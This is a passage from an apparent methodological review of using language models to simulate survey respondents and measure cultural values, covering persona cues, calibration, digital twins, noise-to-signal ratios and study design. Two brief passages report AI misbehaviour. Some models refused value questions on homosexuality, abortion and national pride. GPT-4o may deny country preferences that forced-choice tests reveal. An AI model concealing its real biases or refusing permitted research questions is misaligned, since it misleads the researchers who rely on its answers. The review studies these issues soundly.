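But these correlations mostly reflect differences between questions. Nearly every model will tell a user with crushing chest pain to see a doctor, whatever the cue. Suppose the share of "yes" answers ranges evenly from 5% to 95% across a set of questions. If one cue made "yes" 5 points more common for Black users than for White users on every question, and another made it 5 points less common, the two sets of results would still correlate at about 0.98, although they support opposite conclusions about bias.

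When Weeber and colleagues compared groups directly, the results depended heavily on the cue. They tested for differences between genders, races and age groups on eight tasks, making 24 comparisons per cue. Names in the system prompt produced a significant difference in only one comparison, while explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences in 20. Conversations written by real people, which most resemble ordinary use, did so in nine.

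Another cue produced exactly the same differences between groups in only two of those nine comparisons, and it was a different cue each time. At least one other cue produced a difference in 12 of the 15 comparisons where real conversations showed none. A finding of bias with one cue is therefore a poor predictor of the result with another, even with the same models and questions.

Some effects appeared only when the user stated the attribute. For example, when the prompt mentioned age, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users and told them to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often. Perhaps models treat an explicit statement as a request to use the information. On the Reddit posts and the political texts, the difference between Black and White users often reversed direction when the prompt used an explicit statement instead of a conversation history.

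The real conversations are an imperfect standard for judging the other cues, because there were only five per persona and their topics were not matched. On the Reddit task, each persona received about 52,500 answers across the seven models, and the significance test counted each answer separately. With so many answers, something unrelated to race or gender in a persona's five conversations could produce a significant difference. The study gives convincing evidence that the cues produce different results, but weaker evidence about which cue is right.

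A cue can also change a model's answers without making them differ between groups. On the Reddit task, every cue lowered agreement with the forum's verdict, by up to seven points. Names in the user's message and generated conversations moved results furthest from the baseline overall, even though explicit statements produced the largest differences between groups. Placebo prompts could show how much of such a shift comes simply from adding text.

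Both this study and the one by Lutz and colleagues found that explicit labels produce the largest differences between groups and names produce smaller ones. The pattern appeared both when models played the person and when they talked to the person, so it probably doesn't depend on the task. In Weeber and colleagues' results, the pattern was also similar across models, which differed more in their overall answers than in how each cue changed those answers.

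### The case for richer profiles

All these personas contain very little information. Women disagree on most questions, so even a perfect model could not infer from the word "woman" what a particular woman thinks about taxes. A model given only a gender and a race has to use an average or a stereotype. On this view, the model may be able to simulate people, but researchers have not given it enough information about them.

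The argument is strong for individuals but weaker for groups. If the task is to predict how women as a whole answer a question, "woman" fully describes the target, so missing details about individual respondents can't explain a model's errors about the group. Richer profiles can still help indirectly, because a researcher can simulate many specific women and average their answers.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, used this approach for whole countries. They started from real respondents to the World Values Survey and the ten questions behind the map on which Tao and colleagues had placed Finland and Jordan. Each persona was built and used in four steps:

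1. Take one person's answers to the ten questions.
2. Replace each answer with a sentence about the person, written in advance by a language model and beginning with "You".
3. Give the model all the sentences and ask it a different survey question, recording the probability of each option.
4. Repeat this for other respondents from the same country and average the probabilities.

The sentences had to convey one opinion without implying others. Someone who opposes homosexuality may not be conservative about everything, but a model will tend to respond as if they were. Sentences written to prevent this gave more accurate results than sentences that only stated the opinion. It made no significant difference whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences.

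Abels and colleagues tested 12 models: two versions of Gemma 4, three of Qwen 3.5, two of Ministral 3, three of GPT-5.4 and two recent Gemini models. They chose nine countries and territories from the edges of the values map, including Japan, Sweden, Ghana and Jordan, and added the United Kingdom. The models answered 35 questions that were not used in the personas, on subjects such as religion, trust in institutions and democracy.

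The score was the gap between the predicted and the real national average, as a share of the answer scale. Value personas had a smaller gap than a generic prompt, a country prompt or demographic personas in most combinations of model and country. They helped most in countries that the other prompts represented badly, such as Ghana. They also improved on country prompts for most of the questions.

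With demographic and value personas, the error tended to fall as model size increased, but size had no clear effect with generic and country prompts. This may be because larger models are better at combining ten facts about a person, whereas a country prompt supplies only the country's name. Researchers who test only one type of prompt could therefore reach a conclusion about model size that doesn't hold for other types.

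Adding the sentence about materialist and postmaterialist priorities (roughly, economic security versus self-expression) improved predictions for Japan and Sweden but made them worse for Colombia and Puerto Rico. The models' predictions were also considerably less accurate when they received the ten answers as raw survey responses instead of written sentences.

This is the best evidence for richer profiles because it covers many current models and very different countries. But it tests the models on new questions, not on new people or surveys, so the same respondents supplied both the ten answers in the personas and the answers that the models had to predict. Some of the questions also cover similar topics. For example, the map uses a question about the importance of God, and the test asks how important religion is in the person's life. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions*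 dropped seven variables from its personas to avoid this kind of overlap.

Value personas also contained far more relevant information than the demographic personas they beat, so some advantage is unsurprising. A harder test would compare them with a conventional regression that predicts the new answers from the same ten questions. If the regression did as well, the language model would add little. The method could help a researcher who has already surveyed a country and wants to estimate how people there would answer an extra question. It does not help where no survey exists, because the personas are built from survey answers.

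### Widening the spread without moving the average

Even with value personas, the simulated answers varied much less than people's. Raising the temperature, as Zhou and colleagues did, widens the spread, but on an ordered scale it also pulls the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues corrected for that by adding a second factor:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's probability for option $k$, $r_k$ is the option's position on the scale, and $q_k$ is the corrected probability. $T$ is the temperature, and $\beta$ tilts the flattened distribution towards one end just enough to restore the original average.

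If a model assigns an 80% probability to someone choosing 4 on a five-point scale, the two methods give the following results with $T = 2$.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 1% | 4% | 10% | 80% | 5% | 3.84 |
| Temperature only | 6% | 12% | 18% | 52% | 13% | 3.54 |
| Temperature and tilt | 2% | 7% | 15% | 57% | 19% | 3.84 |

Raising the temperature alone lowers the average by 0.3. The tilt undoes this by moving probability from the low options to the high ones, but the answers are still more spread out than they were originally.

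For each question, Abels and colleagues chose the temperature using human answers to all the other questions. The corrected spread was much closer to the human spread, so the correction carries over to new questions. They did not test it on another survey, where people may disagree more or less. Like the simpler correction, this correction requires some human answers.

The correction is designed to leave every average unchanged. If a model's answers portray Jordanians as much less religious than they are, calibration makes the spread of those answers more realistic, but their average stays wrong.

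### Learning from a person's own ratings

Another option is to leave out the description and let the model learn from a person's past behavior. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how individual annotators would rate texts. The models learned more from an annotator's identity and past ratings than from demographics. Training on demographic profiles also improved predictions, but largely because the models learned the habits of particular annotators.

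A full demographic profile can identify an individual annotator. If only one annotator in a dataset is a 62-year-old Asian man with a doctorate, a model can learn that this profile goes with harsh ratings without learning anything about older people, Asian people or men. Its predictions for that annotator will improve, and demographics will seem to be the reason.

This supports the view that demographic profiles leave out most of what matters about a person. But an identity code helps only with annotators whose ratings are in the training data, because it gives the model no information about anyone else. Accurate predictions of how those annotators rate new texts are therefore no evidence that the model can simulate new people.

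### Digital twins and real polls

The most detailed profiles are used for "digital twins", simulations of specific people built from information about them. In the public dataset Twin-2K-500, more than 2,000 people each answered over 500 questions. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins of these people correctly predicted 72% of the answers that had been held back. They were 88% as accurate as predictions based on each person's own earlier answers, which implies that people repeated those answers about 82% of the time.

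Despite that result, the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects that the same study tested. An experimental effect is a difference in responses between two conditions, such as two wordings of a question. A twin can correctly predict most of a person's stable opinions but still fail to predict how the person will react to a change. The tests also used known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the underlying model's training data, so even the 72% could be too high for new material.

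More recent results are no more encouraging. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the polling firm Verasight reports that the strongest synthetic poll it could build recovered the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions, but failed on almost everything else and within subgroups.

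In their earlier report for Verasight, Morris and colleagues also found that simulated answers could approximate real answers to the most common poll questions but failed on most new ones. We would expect this if models partly recall published polls. It also means that a test on familiar questions is a poor guide to performance on new ones. Verasight has a commercial interest, but the pattern fits the independent results.

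The Pew Research Center's September 2026 test is the most direct challenge to the idea that a fuller description solves the problem. Its synthetic respondents were digital twins rather than bare demographic labels, and Smith reports that they still estimated public opinion poorly. They made large errors for Republicans and Black adults and exaggerated the differences between groups. Smith adds in the companion report that they also made some opinions look nearly universal. Pew is itself a polling organisation, and it holds that polls should ask real people even if AI becomes better at imitating them.

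Pew's findings are compatible with those of Abels and colleagues, because a profile can improve on a country label and still be too inaccurate to replace a poll. Calibration might help with the opinions that looked nearly universal, since part of that problem is that the model's answers vary too little. It would not reduce the exaggerated differences between groups if those are differences in average answers, because it leaves each group's average unchanged.

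## Separating cultural differences from measurement noise

On the map of cultural values that Tao and colleagues used, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra. These distances may be less precise than they look, because a model can answer a question differently when a researcher rewords the prompt or runs it again. A gap between two models, or between a model and a country, needs a cultural explanation only if it is larger than the variation from rewording and rerunning.

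### From ten answers to a point on the map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel created the map. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and trust. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones.

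*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten survey questions that determine a position, five for each axis. The questions for the horizontal axis cover happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, homosexuality, and whether security should come before self-expression as a national goal. Those for the vertical axis cover the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and the qualities children should learn.

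Tao and colleagues built the map from 393,536 people's responses in four steps:

1. Express each answer as a distance from the average answer, in standard deviations. This puts a question with two options on the same footing as one with ten.
2. Use principal component analysis to find two weighted sums of the ten answers that capture as much as possible of the variation between people, then rotate them so that each question counts mainly towards one sum.
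3. Rescale the two sums to get the map coordinates: $x = 1.81\,PC_1 + 0.38$ and $y = 1.61\,PC_2 - 0.01$.
4. Average the positions of the people in each country.

A model's ten answers go through the first three steps with the same averages and weights. The two sums capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so two models at the same point can still differ a lot in their answers.

Changing one answer can move a model far on the map. The trust question has two options, that most people can be trusted or that you need to be very careful. If 75% of people choose "very careful", the standard deviation is 0.43, and switching answers moves a model by 2.3 standard deviations on that question. If the question had a weight of 0.2 in the first sum, the model would move about 0.8 on the map, four times the distance between GPT-4o and Finland. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings,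 so if the answer switched under only one wording, the average would move by 0.08.

All five OpenAI models tested fell on the self-expression side and most resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The models differed more on the vertical axis, with no trend over time. Cultural prompting reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the 107 countries and territories from 2.42 to 1.57, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's only from 3.35 to 2.83.

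The ten wordings were close synonyms, such as "typical person" for "average human being", and the temperature was 0, so the study was unlikely to detect how much the positions depended on prompt style or random variation.

### Comparing noise with the spread between models

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad asked 12 models the same ten questions, using 30 versions of the prompt. Ten versions used the wordings from the earlier study. Another ten had a friendly tone, with phrases such as "share your honest thoughts", and the last ten had what they call a combative tone, which told the model to answer directly and decisively. They also ran one prompt ten times with different seeds, the numbers that start a model's random choice of tokens.

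They combined the results in a noise-to-signal ratio for each model $m$ and question $q$:

$$NSR(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the model's answers across the ten seeds, and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is their standard deviation across the 30 prompts. The "cultural signal", $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$, is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means a single answer from the model is too noisy to show how the model differs from the others.

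For example, the petition question has three options: have signed one, might sign one, or never would. GPT-4o mini's $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ was 0.52, the value ten answers would give if split six to four between adjacent options. Its $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ was 0.45 and its $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ was 0.54, so the ratio is (0.52 + 0.45)/0.54, or about 1.8. On the homosexuality question, the model gave the same answer every time, for a ratio of 0.

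Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate the ratio for 117 pairs of model and question. It exceeded 1 in 49 of them and 2 in 14. The abortion question had the highest median ratio, 1.38, and the question about children's qualities had the lowest, 0. The positions below are averages over the ten wordings in the standard tone.

| Model | Horizontal (self-expression) | Vertical (secular) | Median NSR | Questions with NSR above 1 |
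|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.05 | -1.72 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | -1.51 | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.00 | -1.16 | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.38 | -0.60 | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
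| Yi 6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | could not be placed | could not be placed | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT 7B | could not be placed | could not be placed | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |

The Qwen2.5 models come from one developer, but the 3-billion-parameter version is 4.56 units above the 7-billion one on the vertical axis. A researcher who tested only one of them could have reached a very different conclusion about the family, or about Chinese models generally.

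Noise doesn't explain that gap. Qwen2.5 3B had no ratio above 1 and gave almost the same answers in every tone, yet it is so far up the map that it lies outside the published chart. Rystrøm and colleagues linked self-consistency to alignment, but this model's self-consistency doesn't make its answers a valid measure of any culture.

### What the noise-to-signal ratio can show

The biggest problem with the ratio is its denominator, which measures how much models differ from each other, not how much countries do. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer to a question, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ would be close to zero and even slight variation would produce a large ratio, although a researcher could be confident about the models' answers. Adding a few models with unusual answers would lower the ratio. If they doubled $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ on the petition question, GPT-4o mini's ratio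 would fall to 0.9 without any change in its answers.

A large spread between models can also hide instability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a ratio of only 0.57 on homosexuality, but 25 of the other 29 prompts produced a different answer from the first prompt. Its answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on the ten-point scale, and the ratio is low only because $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ was 2.16.

Nguyen and Ahmad call it conservative to add the two noise terms, because the sum is an upper limit on the noise. Adding them reduces the risk of trusting an unreliable answer, but it also makes more answers fail. Independent sources of noise combine as $\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}$, which lowers GPT-4o mini's petition ratio from about 1.8 to 1.3. When this formula is applied to all the published standard deviations, about 37 of the 117 pairs, nearly a third, still fail with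 ratios above 1.

The seed noise estimates for the closed models are too low. Claude's estimate is zero on every question because Anthropic's interface has no seed setting and the runs were deterministic, and the estimate for the OpenAI models is a lower limit. But the OpenAI models also answered the 30 prompts at their default temperature, so $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ probably includes some random variation that the sum counts twice. Their total noise estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

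The ratio also describes a single answer, while the positions on the map are averages. If the wording changes answers at random, an average over $n$ prompts has $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the noise. For GPT-4o mini on petitions, averaging over 30 prompts would reduce 0.45 to about 0.08, well below the spread between models. A high ratio is therefore a better reason to distrust a single answer than an average. But averaging doesn't help if all the prompts shift the answers in the same direction.

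### Tone

Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 map units, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the standard tone, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by at most 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tones moved models towards self-expression and secular values, and the combative tone raised their vertical position on the map by 0.51.

Some of this may be a reasonable response to the prompts, since a person told to be frank might also answer differently about religion or abortion. The size of Mistral's shift is also uncertain, because it gave usable answers to only 18 of the 30 prompts on the importance of God and 18 on abortion. Its positions in different tones may therefore be based on unequal numbers of wordings.

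### Refusals and reworded questions

Two of the models have no position because they declined to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B declined those on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT 7B, which was trained further on Arabic text, declined the one on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad left these refusals out of the calculation instead of treating them as perfectly stable answers.

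They blame safety training, which is plausible for homosexuality and abortion. A simpler explanation for national pride is that the prompt tells the model it is an average human being and asks how proud it is of its nationality without giving it one.

The refusals also depended on temperature. AceGPT gave no usable answer about national pride at temperature 0 but answered in five of the ten seed runs at temperature 1. Llama answered the homosexuality question in three of ten. A researcher who used only temperature 1 could have placed AceGPT on the map using its five answers without seeing the refusals at temperature 0.

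Nguyen and Ahmad filled in AceGPT's missing answer with the midpoint of the scale. This put the model near East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby. They argue that this counts against the idea that training on a culture's texts moves a model towards its values, but the evidence is very weak because it comes from one model, questioned only in English, with one answer filled in and several others based on few valid responses.

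Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers worse. An earlier version of the study asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused the original question about how important God is. The change kept more answers in the data, but the median ratio for the reworded question was 1.45, the highest of the ten questions, and one model's ratio was 7.31. Restoring the survey's wording lowered the median to 0.95.

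### The Western tendency

All ten models that could be placed were on the self-expression side, including the four from Chinese developers. Their average position was (2.97, 0.59), only 0.39 from a reference position for the GPT models of (3.35, 0.50). This supports the broad result from Tao and colleagues, but the individual models' positions varied widely. Yi 6B, a Chinese model, was closest to the reference, at a distance of 0.08, but it was also the noisiest of the 12 models, with a ratio above 1 on nine questions.

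The two studies built the map slightly differently, so exact distances are hard to compare. Tao and colleagues measured an answer's distance from the average in standard deviations between individuals. Nguyen and Ahmad used the standard deviation between the averages of 88 countries, which is smaller. Suppose 75% of people say you need to be careful with others, and this share has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between countries. A model that answers that most people can be trusted is 1.7 standard deviations from the average by the first method and 5 by the second. This may partly explain why GPT-4o mini ended up as far out as 6.05.

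The cause of the tendency is unclear. Tao and colleagues suggested that English prompts, skewed training data or the values of the American developers might explain it. Nguyen and Ahmad think it comes more from the test itself, which reduces ten questions in English to two dimensions. Neither study can separate these explanations, because both used only English.

It would help to know what score random answers would get. A model that answered at random would say half the time that most people can be trusted. If only a quarter of people say so, the model would look unusually trusting, and its score would shift towards self-expression. This could explain some of the tendency towards self-expression in small, erratic models. It wouldn't explain the tendency in GPT-4o, which chose the most accepting answer on homosexuality under every prompt.

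### Option order and answer format

Khan and colleagues compared noise with the spread between countries, which is a better benchmark. They gave five models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large) 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, each with four ordered options. In one test they reversed the order of the options, and in another they varied whether the model had to answer with the option's number or its full text.

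On a scale from 0 to 1, answers from 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, about a third of the step between adjacent options. Changing the order or the answer format often shifted the models' average answer by more than this standard deviation. Ahnert and colleagues had also found that answers depend on the format, but had not compared the effect with real cultural differences.

Khan and colleagues also tested preferences indirectly. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs, each in two opposing cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist. The models then rated 600 such pairs, 100 for each of Hofstede's six dimensions, while the researchers varied four features of the task.

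- **Rating scale.** Using four, five or six points made a statistically significant difference on five of the six dimensions, but the effects were small, at 0.03 to 0.09.
- **Comparing or rating separately.** Whether the model compared two letters or rated each by itself made a significant difference on three dimensions, with effects of up to 0.17.
- **Role.** Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach had effects of up to 0.37.
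- **Reasons.** Asking the model to explain its choice had the largest effect, 0.77, on long-term versus short-term orientation.

Some of these changes are not trivial. A hiring manager and an applicant may want different things from a letter, and giving reasons is a different task from giving a number. The instructions for giving reasons were also inconsistent, because they asked for the explanation before the rating but the answer template put the rating first. The results still show that a preference measured in one version of the task may not appear in another, although power distance changed little in any version.

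### Predicting one cultural dimension from another

A model that matches a country on a few values may not match it on others. Khan and colleagues tested a related idea by checking whether fewer dimensions group countries into the same clusters as all six of Hofstede's dimensions. They used people's scores from 65 countries and the models' answers when prompted as people from those countries. With only one or two dimensions, agreement with the six-dimension clusters was close to chance.

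This was true of people as well as models, so it isn't evidence of a defect specific to language models. Agreement rises as more dimensions are included because five of the six dimensions contain most of the information used to make the original clusters.

To save on computing, Khan and colleagues divided the 65 countries between the five models, so each model simulated a different set of 13. Two countries could end up in different clusters because Claude simulated one and Llama the other. The test therefore can't show how consistently any one model represents culture across dimensions. But it does show that a result on one or two of Hofstede's dimensions is a poor basis for general claims about a country's values.

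### Can prompts steer a model towards a country?

Khan and colleagues tested steerability by prompting the five models to answer the 180 questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. They then calculated the ratio of the distance between models and people to the distance between people from different countries. This ratio was 6.14 with a simple instruction and 1.94 with a prompt that software had optimised using human answers to some of the questions. Even the best single model had ratios of 5.66 and 1.38.

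The figure of 6.14 is hard to reconcile with the other results. If the standard deviation between countries is 0.114, two countries typically differ by about 0.16 on a question. Multiplying that difference by 6.14 gives a gap of 0.99, almost the whole scale, while random answers would typically be off by about 0.4. The figure of 6.14 and the standard deviation may not have been calculated on the same scale. With the ratio of 1.94, the gap would be about 0.31, which is much more believable.

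The comparison may also make the models look less accurate than they are. A model gives one answer, but a country's answers are spread over several options, and the paper does not specify how it reduced them to one number. If it used averages, even a correct answer could look wrong. For example, if 40% of people choose the first of four options and 20% choose each of the others, the country's average is 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, while a model that correctly gives the most common answer scores 0.

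None of this supports the claim that a country prompt makes a model answer as the country's people would. But the test has no baseline without a persona, so it can't show whether the prompts helped. Tao and colleagues included that baseline and found that naming the country usually reduced the distance. Both results can hold, because a prompt can move a model's answers closer to the target country's and still leave them further away than a neighbouring country's are.

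### Does GPT-4o value lives differently by country?

The sharpest dispute about answer formats concerns a claim by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They gave models pairs of outcomes and told them to reply only "A" or "B", repeating each question and swapping the order of the two outcomes. They then used the choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model prefers.

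For $N$ lives from country $X$, they fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

The exchange rate is the ratio of lives at which the utilities for two countries are equal. If $a$ is the same for both, the rate is $e^{(b_Y-b_X)/a}$. With $a = 0.5$, a utility gap of 0.5 gives a rate of 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 1.15 gives 10 to 1. Because utility is logarithmic in the number of lives, a modest error in the estimated utilities could change the exchange rate a lot.

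Khan and colleagues suspected that forcing GPT-4o to choose between countries was creating its preference for some of them. They asked it whether it would rather save a person from one country or a person from another, for every pair of 11 countries and in both orders. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, some countries scored higher than others. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time.

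This result changes what the original finding can mean. A person who thinks two lives are equally valuable may still lean one way when forced to pick, so calling that lean the person's valuation of human life would be misleading. But the neutral answer doesn't prove equal treatment either. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked outright, and tuning could easily have taught it to say that all lives are equal while leaving a bias that appears in other decisions.

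The test also covered only one model and always compared one life with one life. A ten-to-one exchange rate implies that GPT-4o would choose one Japanese person even over, say, five Americans. Offering that choice with a neutral option would test the claim directly. If GPT-4o saved the five Americans, the ten-to-one rate would be wrong for that format.

An appendix to *Utility Engineering* partly answers this kind of objection. Some models always choose "A" when they have no clear preference, and averaging over both orders of the options turns this into an even split. For example, GPT-4o always chose "A" between $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. This is a good argument that a forced-choice test can still work when a model is indifferent. However, it explains a bias towards one position, but not why a ranking of countries would disappear when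 a neutral option is added.

The paper also reports that GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar across languages, phrasings and option labels. This similarity is weaker support than it seems, because the outcomes in the general set differed widely, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Their utilities would correlate highly between phrasings even if the small differences between countries changed completely.

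In the version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Mazeika and colleagues moved the exchange rates to an appendix but kept the claim that they reveal concerning biases. They also added a comparison with random choices, in which utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out choices and 50.3% of those made by a program that picked at random. This shows that GPT-4o's choices are consistent within the forced-choice format, which Khan and colleagues' result doesn't contradict. The conference paper doesn't cite Khan and colleagues' study, and its main text doesn't discuss a neutral option. Arctotherium's later rerun in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* used a similar method to the original, so it doesn't settle the question either.

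### How much precision is left

Khan and colleagues do not conclude that cultural evaluations are worthless, and they accept that stability and steerability may hold in some circumstances. The noise matters most for fine comparisons. GPT-4o was only 0.25 closer to Finland than to the Netherlands, a gap too small to be worth explaining when the combative tone alone raised the average model by 0.51.

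Its distance from Jordan, however, is 4.10, which is much larger than the biggest shift that Nguyen and Ahmad produced by changing the tone, even allowing for the differences between the two maps. Random noise probably also has little effect on the average benefit of cultural prompting, because that average covers 107 countries and territories and, for the newer models, ten wordings. The gain for any one country is less certain, because Tao and colleagues measured it in only one tone.

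## Designing a study whose findings generalise

Suppose a researcher adds personas to two models and tests each on two datasets. The figures in this invented example are conditioning effects, so a positive number means the persona brought the model's answers closer to people's.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.04 | -0.02 | +0.01 |
| Model B | -0.01 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
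| Average | +0.015 | +0.005 | +0.01 |

Personas help model A on dataset 1 but make it worse on dataset 2, and the reverse is true for model B. A researcher who tested only dataset 1 would therefore recommend personas for A and not for B, while one who tested only dataset 2 would recommend the opposite. The averages hide this pattern, showing only a small benefit from personas and no apparent difference between the models.

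The interaction is what is left of a result after subtracting the overall average and the model's and dataset's differences from that average. The overall average gain is 0.01. Model A's average equals it, and dataset 1's is 0.005 higher, so without an interaction A would gain 0.015 on dataset 1. It gains 0.04, so the interaction is +0.025. The same subtraction gives +0.025 for B on dataset 2 and -0.025 for the other two combinations. The interaction is two and a half times the average effect, so it can reverse the conclusion by turning an average gain into a loss.

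To find an interaction like this, a researcher has to test every model on every dataset. Statisticians call this crossing, and the procedure below is based on it.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| State which models, datasets, groups and prompts the claim covers | Treating a result from one system as a fact about language models |
| Cross models, sizes within families, datasets, wordings and seeds | Mistaking an effect of the developer, dataset or wording for an effect of size or persona |
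| Choose several baselines, including a placebo | Crediting the persona with a gain that any extra text or a simple average would produce |
| Fix the analysis, model versions and refusal rules in advance | Reporting the most favourable of many possible analyses |
| Estimate the interactions | Averaging away a reversal |
| Test on held-out data | Mistaking a good fit to familiar material for a general pattern |
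| Report results by group | Hiding harm to a small group behind a gain for a large one |
| Limit the claim to the range the study tested | Extending a result to languages, groups or models without evidence |

### How many models and datasets

If a study's models and datasets are samples from larger populations, its average gain depends partly on which ones the researcher happened to choose. With $M$ models, $D$ datasets and $n$ texts for each combination, the variance of the average gain is

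$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{data}}}{D} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{MD} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{MDn}.$$

Each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. The first three describe how much the gain varies between models, between datasets and between pairings of the two, and the last describes how much it varies between individual texts. Suppose the first three are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02, and there are enough texts to make the last term negligible. With one model and one dataset, the variance is 0.0004 + 0.0009 + 0.0004 = 0.0017, and the standard error is its square root, 0.041.

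| Models | Datasets | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.014 |

Even with five models and four datasets, an average gain of +0.01 could easily arise by chance. Doubling the number of models would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from having only four datasets.

More texts alone can't solve the problem. If the gain on individual texts has a standard deviation of 0.2, a study of one model and one dataset has a standard error of 0.046 with 100 texts and 0.041 with 10,000, and adding more texts wouldn't lower it further. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks where a language model judges other models' answers. If some judges favour some systems, adding judges reduces the resulting error, but adding test questions doesn't.

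Crossing also makes comparisons between models more precise. If researchers test models A and B on the same dataset, anything about that dataset that makes personas work well for both models cancels out of the difference between them. With the standard deviations above, the standard error of that difference is 0.028, compared with 0.051 if they test A on one dataset and B on another.

The obvious objection is cost, but the last term of the formula depends only on the total number of answers. Running 10,000 texts through one model takes as many calls as running 500 texts from each of four datasets through five models, and the second design has less than half the standard error. The human data are a more serious expense, because every extra dataset needs its own ratings or survey answers, so most studies will have to rely on public datasets. (The formula is also slightly optimistic about texts.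 If all the models rate the same texts, they share some of the error, and adding models doesn't remove it.)

Another objection is that models are not independent samples. They learn from much of the same web text, and some are direct descendants of others. If the gains of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, then $M$ models are worth only

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At $\rho = 0.5$, five models count as 1.7, and the standard error for five models and four datasets rises from 0.018 to 0.022. Zhou and colleagues, who compared seven pairs of base and tuned models, accordingly describe them as related and not as independent replications. Two of the pairs even share a base model. The best remedy is to choose models from several unrelated families and to treat the sizes within a family as variations on one model. Including at least two sizes from each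 family also keeps the effect of size separate from that of the developer.

Nobody knows the standard deviations in advance, and a small pilot study estimates them badly. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that divides the variation in scores among its sources. With only three models, the estimated variance between models was 0.077, but its 95% interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136. Calculations like those in the table therefore help researchers choose between designs, but they don't guarantee a particular precision.

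### Wordings, cues and repeated runs

In Kishore's example, three models rate the appropriateness of 120 written requests by learners of English, with four wordings of the instructions and five runs per wording. The data are simulated, so the figures illustrate the method and are not evidence of how real models behave. Repeated runs with the same model and wording agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91 to 0.94). A researcher who checked only the agreement between repeated runs would think a single rating was highly reliable.

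The generalizability coefficient gives a less favourable estimate. It is the share of the variation in scores that reflects consistent differences between the texts and would remain if the study used other acceptable models and wordings.

| Ratings per text | How the researcher obtains them | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one model, one wording | 0.74 |
| 5 | one model, one wording, five runs | 0.78 |
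| 4 | one model, four wordings | 0.84 |
| 4 | two models, two wordings | 0.88 |
| 6 | three models, two wordings | 0.91 |

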